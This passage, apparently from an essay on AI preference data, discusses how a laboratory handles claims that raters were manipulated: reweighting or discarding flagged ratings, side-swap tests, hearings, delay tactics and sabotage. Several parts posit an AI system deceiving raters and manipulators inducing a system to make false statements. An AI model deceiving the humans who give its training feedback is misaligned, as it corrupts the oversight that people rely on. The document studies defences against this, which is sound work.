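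Reducing the weight of flagged ratings is harsher, because the raters have no say. The laboratory could count each flagged rating as 0.53 of a vote, since it has a 53% chance of being sound. A would then win by about 479 to 441. But this assumes that flagged ratings for A and B are equally likely to be sound, and the side-swap test gives good reason to doubt that.

Some training methods reduce weights automatically. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each rating a reliability w and calculates the probability of the rater's answer as wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is the probability that the true preference matches the answer. A rating counts fully at w = 1, carries no information at w = ½, and counts as evidence for the opposite answer below ½. A laboratory should rule out values below ½ on a contested question, because they would turn a vote for A into a vote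 for B. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also lowers the weight of comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. This makes sense if they disagree because of careless mistakes, but on the road charge it would give people's answers less weight because the question divides the public.

Discarding ratings is the most severe remedy. Doing so after one review would remove more sound ratings than exploited ones, so the laboratory should allow it only when the adjudicators have passed the side-swap test, independent reviewers have confirmed the flags, and the raters have had a chance to reply.

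### The decision

The laboratory had announced that it would not reduce or discard any ratings if the side-swap test gave a p-value below 0.05. It therefore publishes both results, names 540 to 460 as the result that stands, and reports the failed test.

The laboratory also asks the flagged raters again, telling a randomly chosen half about the influence before they answer and the other half afterwards. Each half includes 65 raters who originally chose A. In the half told first, 15 of them now choose B, compared with 10 in the other half. If the difference is real, telling all 130 first would have moved about ten of them from A to B. The sample is small, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 28 raters, is below the 41 who would have to switch for B to win. The flagged raters who originally chose B show no such difference. The laboratory keeps A as the result and appoints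 new adjudicators for its next panel.

### When the requirements conflict

Suppose the city council votes on the charge on Friday and wants the panel's result, but the raters have two weeks to answer the accusation. The laboratory should limit the remedies it offers before it considers shortening the hearing. It can publish both results on Thursday, mark the accusation as unresolved, and finish the hearing later. If the council must rely on a single figure, the original result should stand, because the accuser has not yet proved the accusation. This could let a majority whose judgment was exploited decide the vote. If the council could not undo its decision, postponing the vote would be better than rushing the hearing.

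The laboratory has a duty to give reasons, but it may want to hide how it discovered a concealed sponsor, perhaps because a whistleblower told it. It can withhold the whistleblower's name and still tell the raters who the sponsor was and what the payment was for. If it cannot reveal even that, the raters cannot respond to the accusation, and the laboratory should do no more than publish both results. An independent adviser who reads the secret file for the raters would help, but could not ask the raters about details that only they know.

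Hearings also make it hard to hide the conclusion from adjudicators, since a rater who explains why she changed her mind will usually reveal which answer she chose. The laboratory can have adjudicators reach a first verdict without knowing her answer, then have different reviewers hear her explanation. If the reviewers uphold far more flags on one side than the other, the laboratory should put them through the side-swap test as well.

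The laboratory's record of the result it wanted creates a similar problem, because adjudicators who read it may try to please the laboratory. The outside body can hold the record and release it with the verdict.

### Using the safeguards to cause delay

Every safeguard takes time, so if an accusation were enough to suspend a result, someone who disliked the majority for A could keep the result unpublished by making repeated accusations. The laboratory should therefore publish the original result on schedule, with a note about the accusation.

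Delay could also help a company whose system had deceived raters. The sample notice to raters promised that a result would count again if reviewers missed their deadline, so the company could file enough challenges to make them late.

Public institutions may already face a similar but unplanned surge in claims. Scottish Legal News reports in *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* that claims rose by 39% in a year, the backlog reached 64,000, and judges warned that AI was increasing the number and complexity of submissions. The judges' warning does not measure AI's effect, and *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) treats how much AI contributes to growing caseloads as a question that institutions still have to answer.

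Even if the reviewers consider each distinct reason only once, they may miss their deadline, because AI can easily make every challenge look different. The laboratory could let the outside body extend the deadline once, for a fixed period. The laboratory should not control the extension itself, because it could use one to keep a weak verdict in force.

A laboratory could model its treatment of repeated misuse on the EU's Digital Services Act. Under a provision quoted in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, platforms must stop handling a person's complaints for a reasonable period if that person frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first and judge each case separately. A laboratory should apply such a rule only to challenges with no arguable basis. A rater does not misuse the process by losing an honest challenge or by using AI to write one.

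Manipulators can also exploit the definition. A group that opposes the road charge could get a system to make false statements in favour of it, so that adjudicators discard the ratings of people who chose A. The requirement that a rater's view shifted at or after the false statement gives some protection, but not to raters who changed their minds later for good reasons. The laboratory should therefore investigate who caused a violation as well as whom it seemed to help. If it suspects sabotage, it should ask the affected raters again instead of discarding their ratings, because discarding them is what the saboteur wanted.
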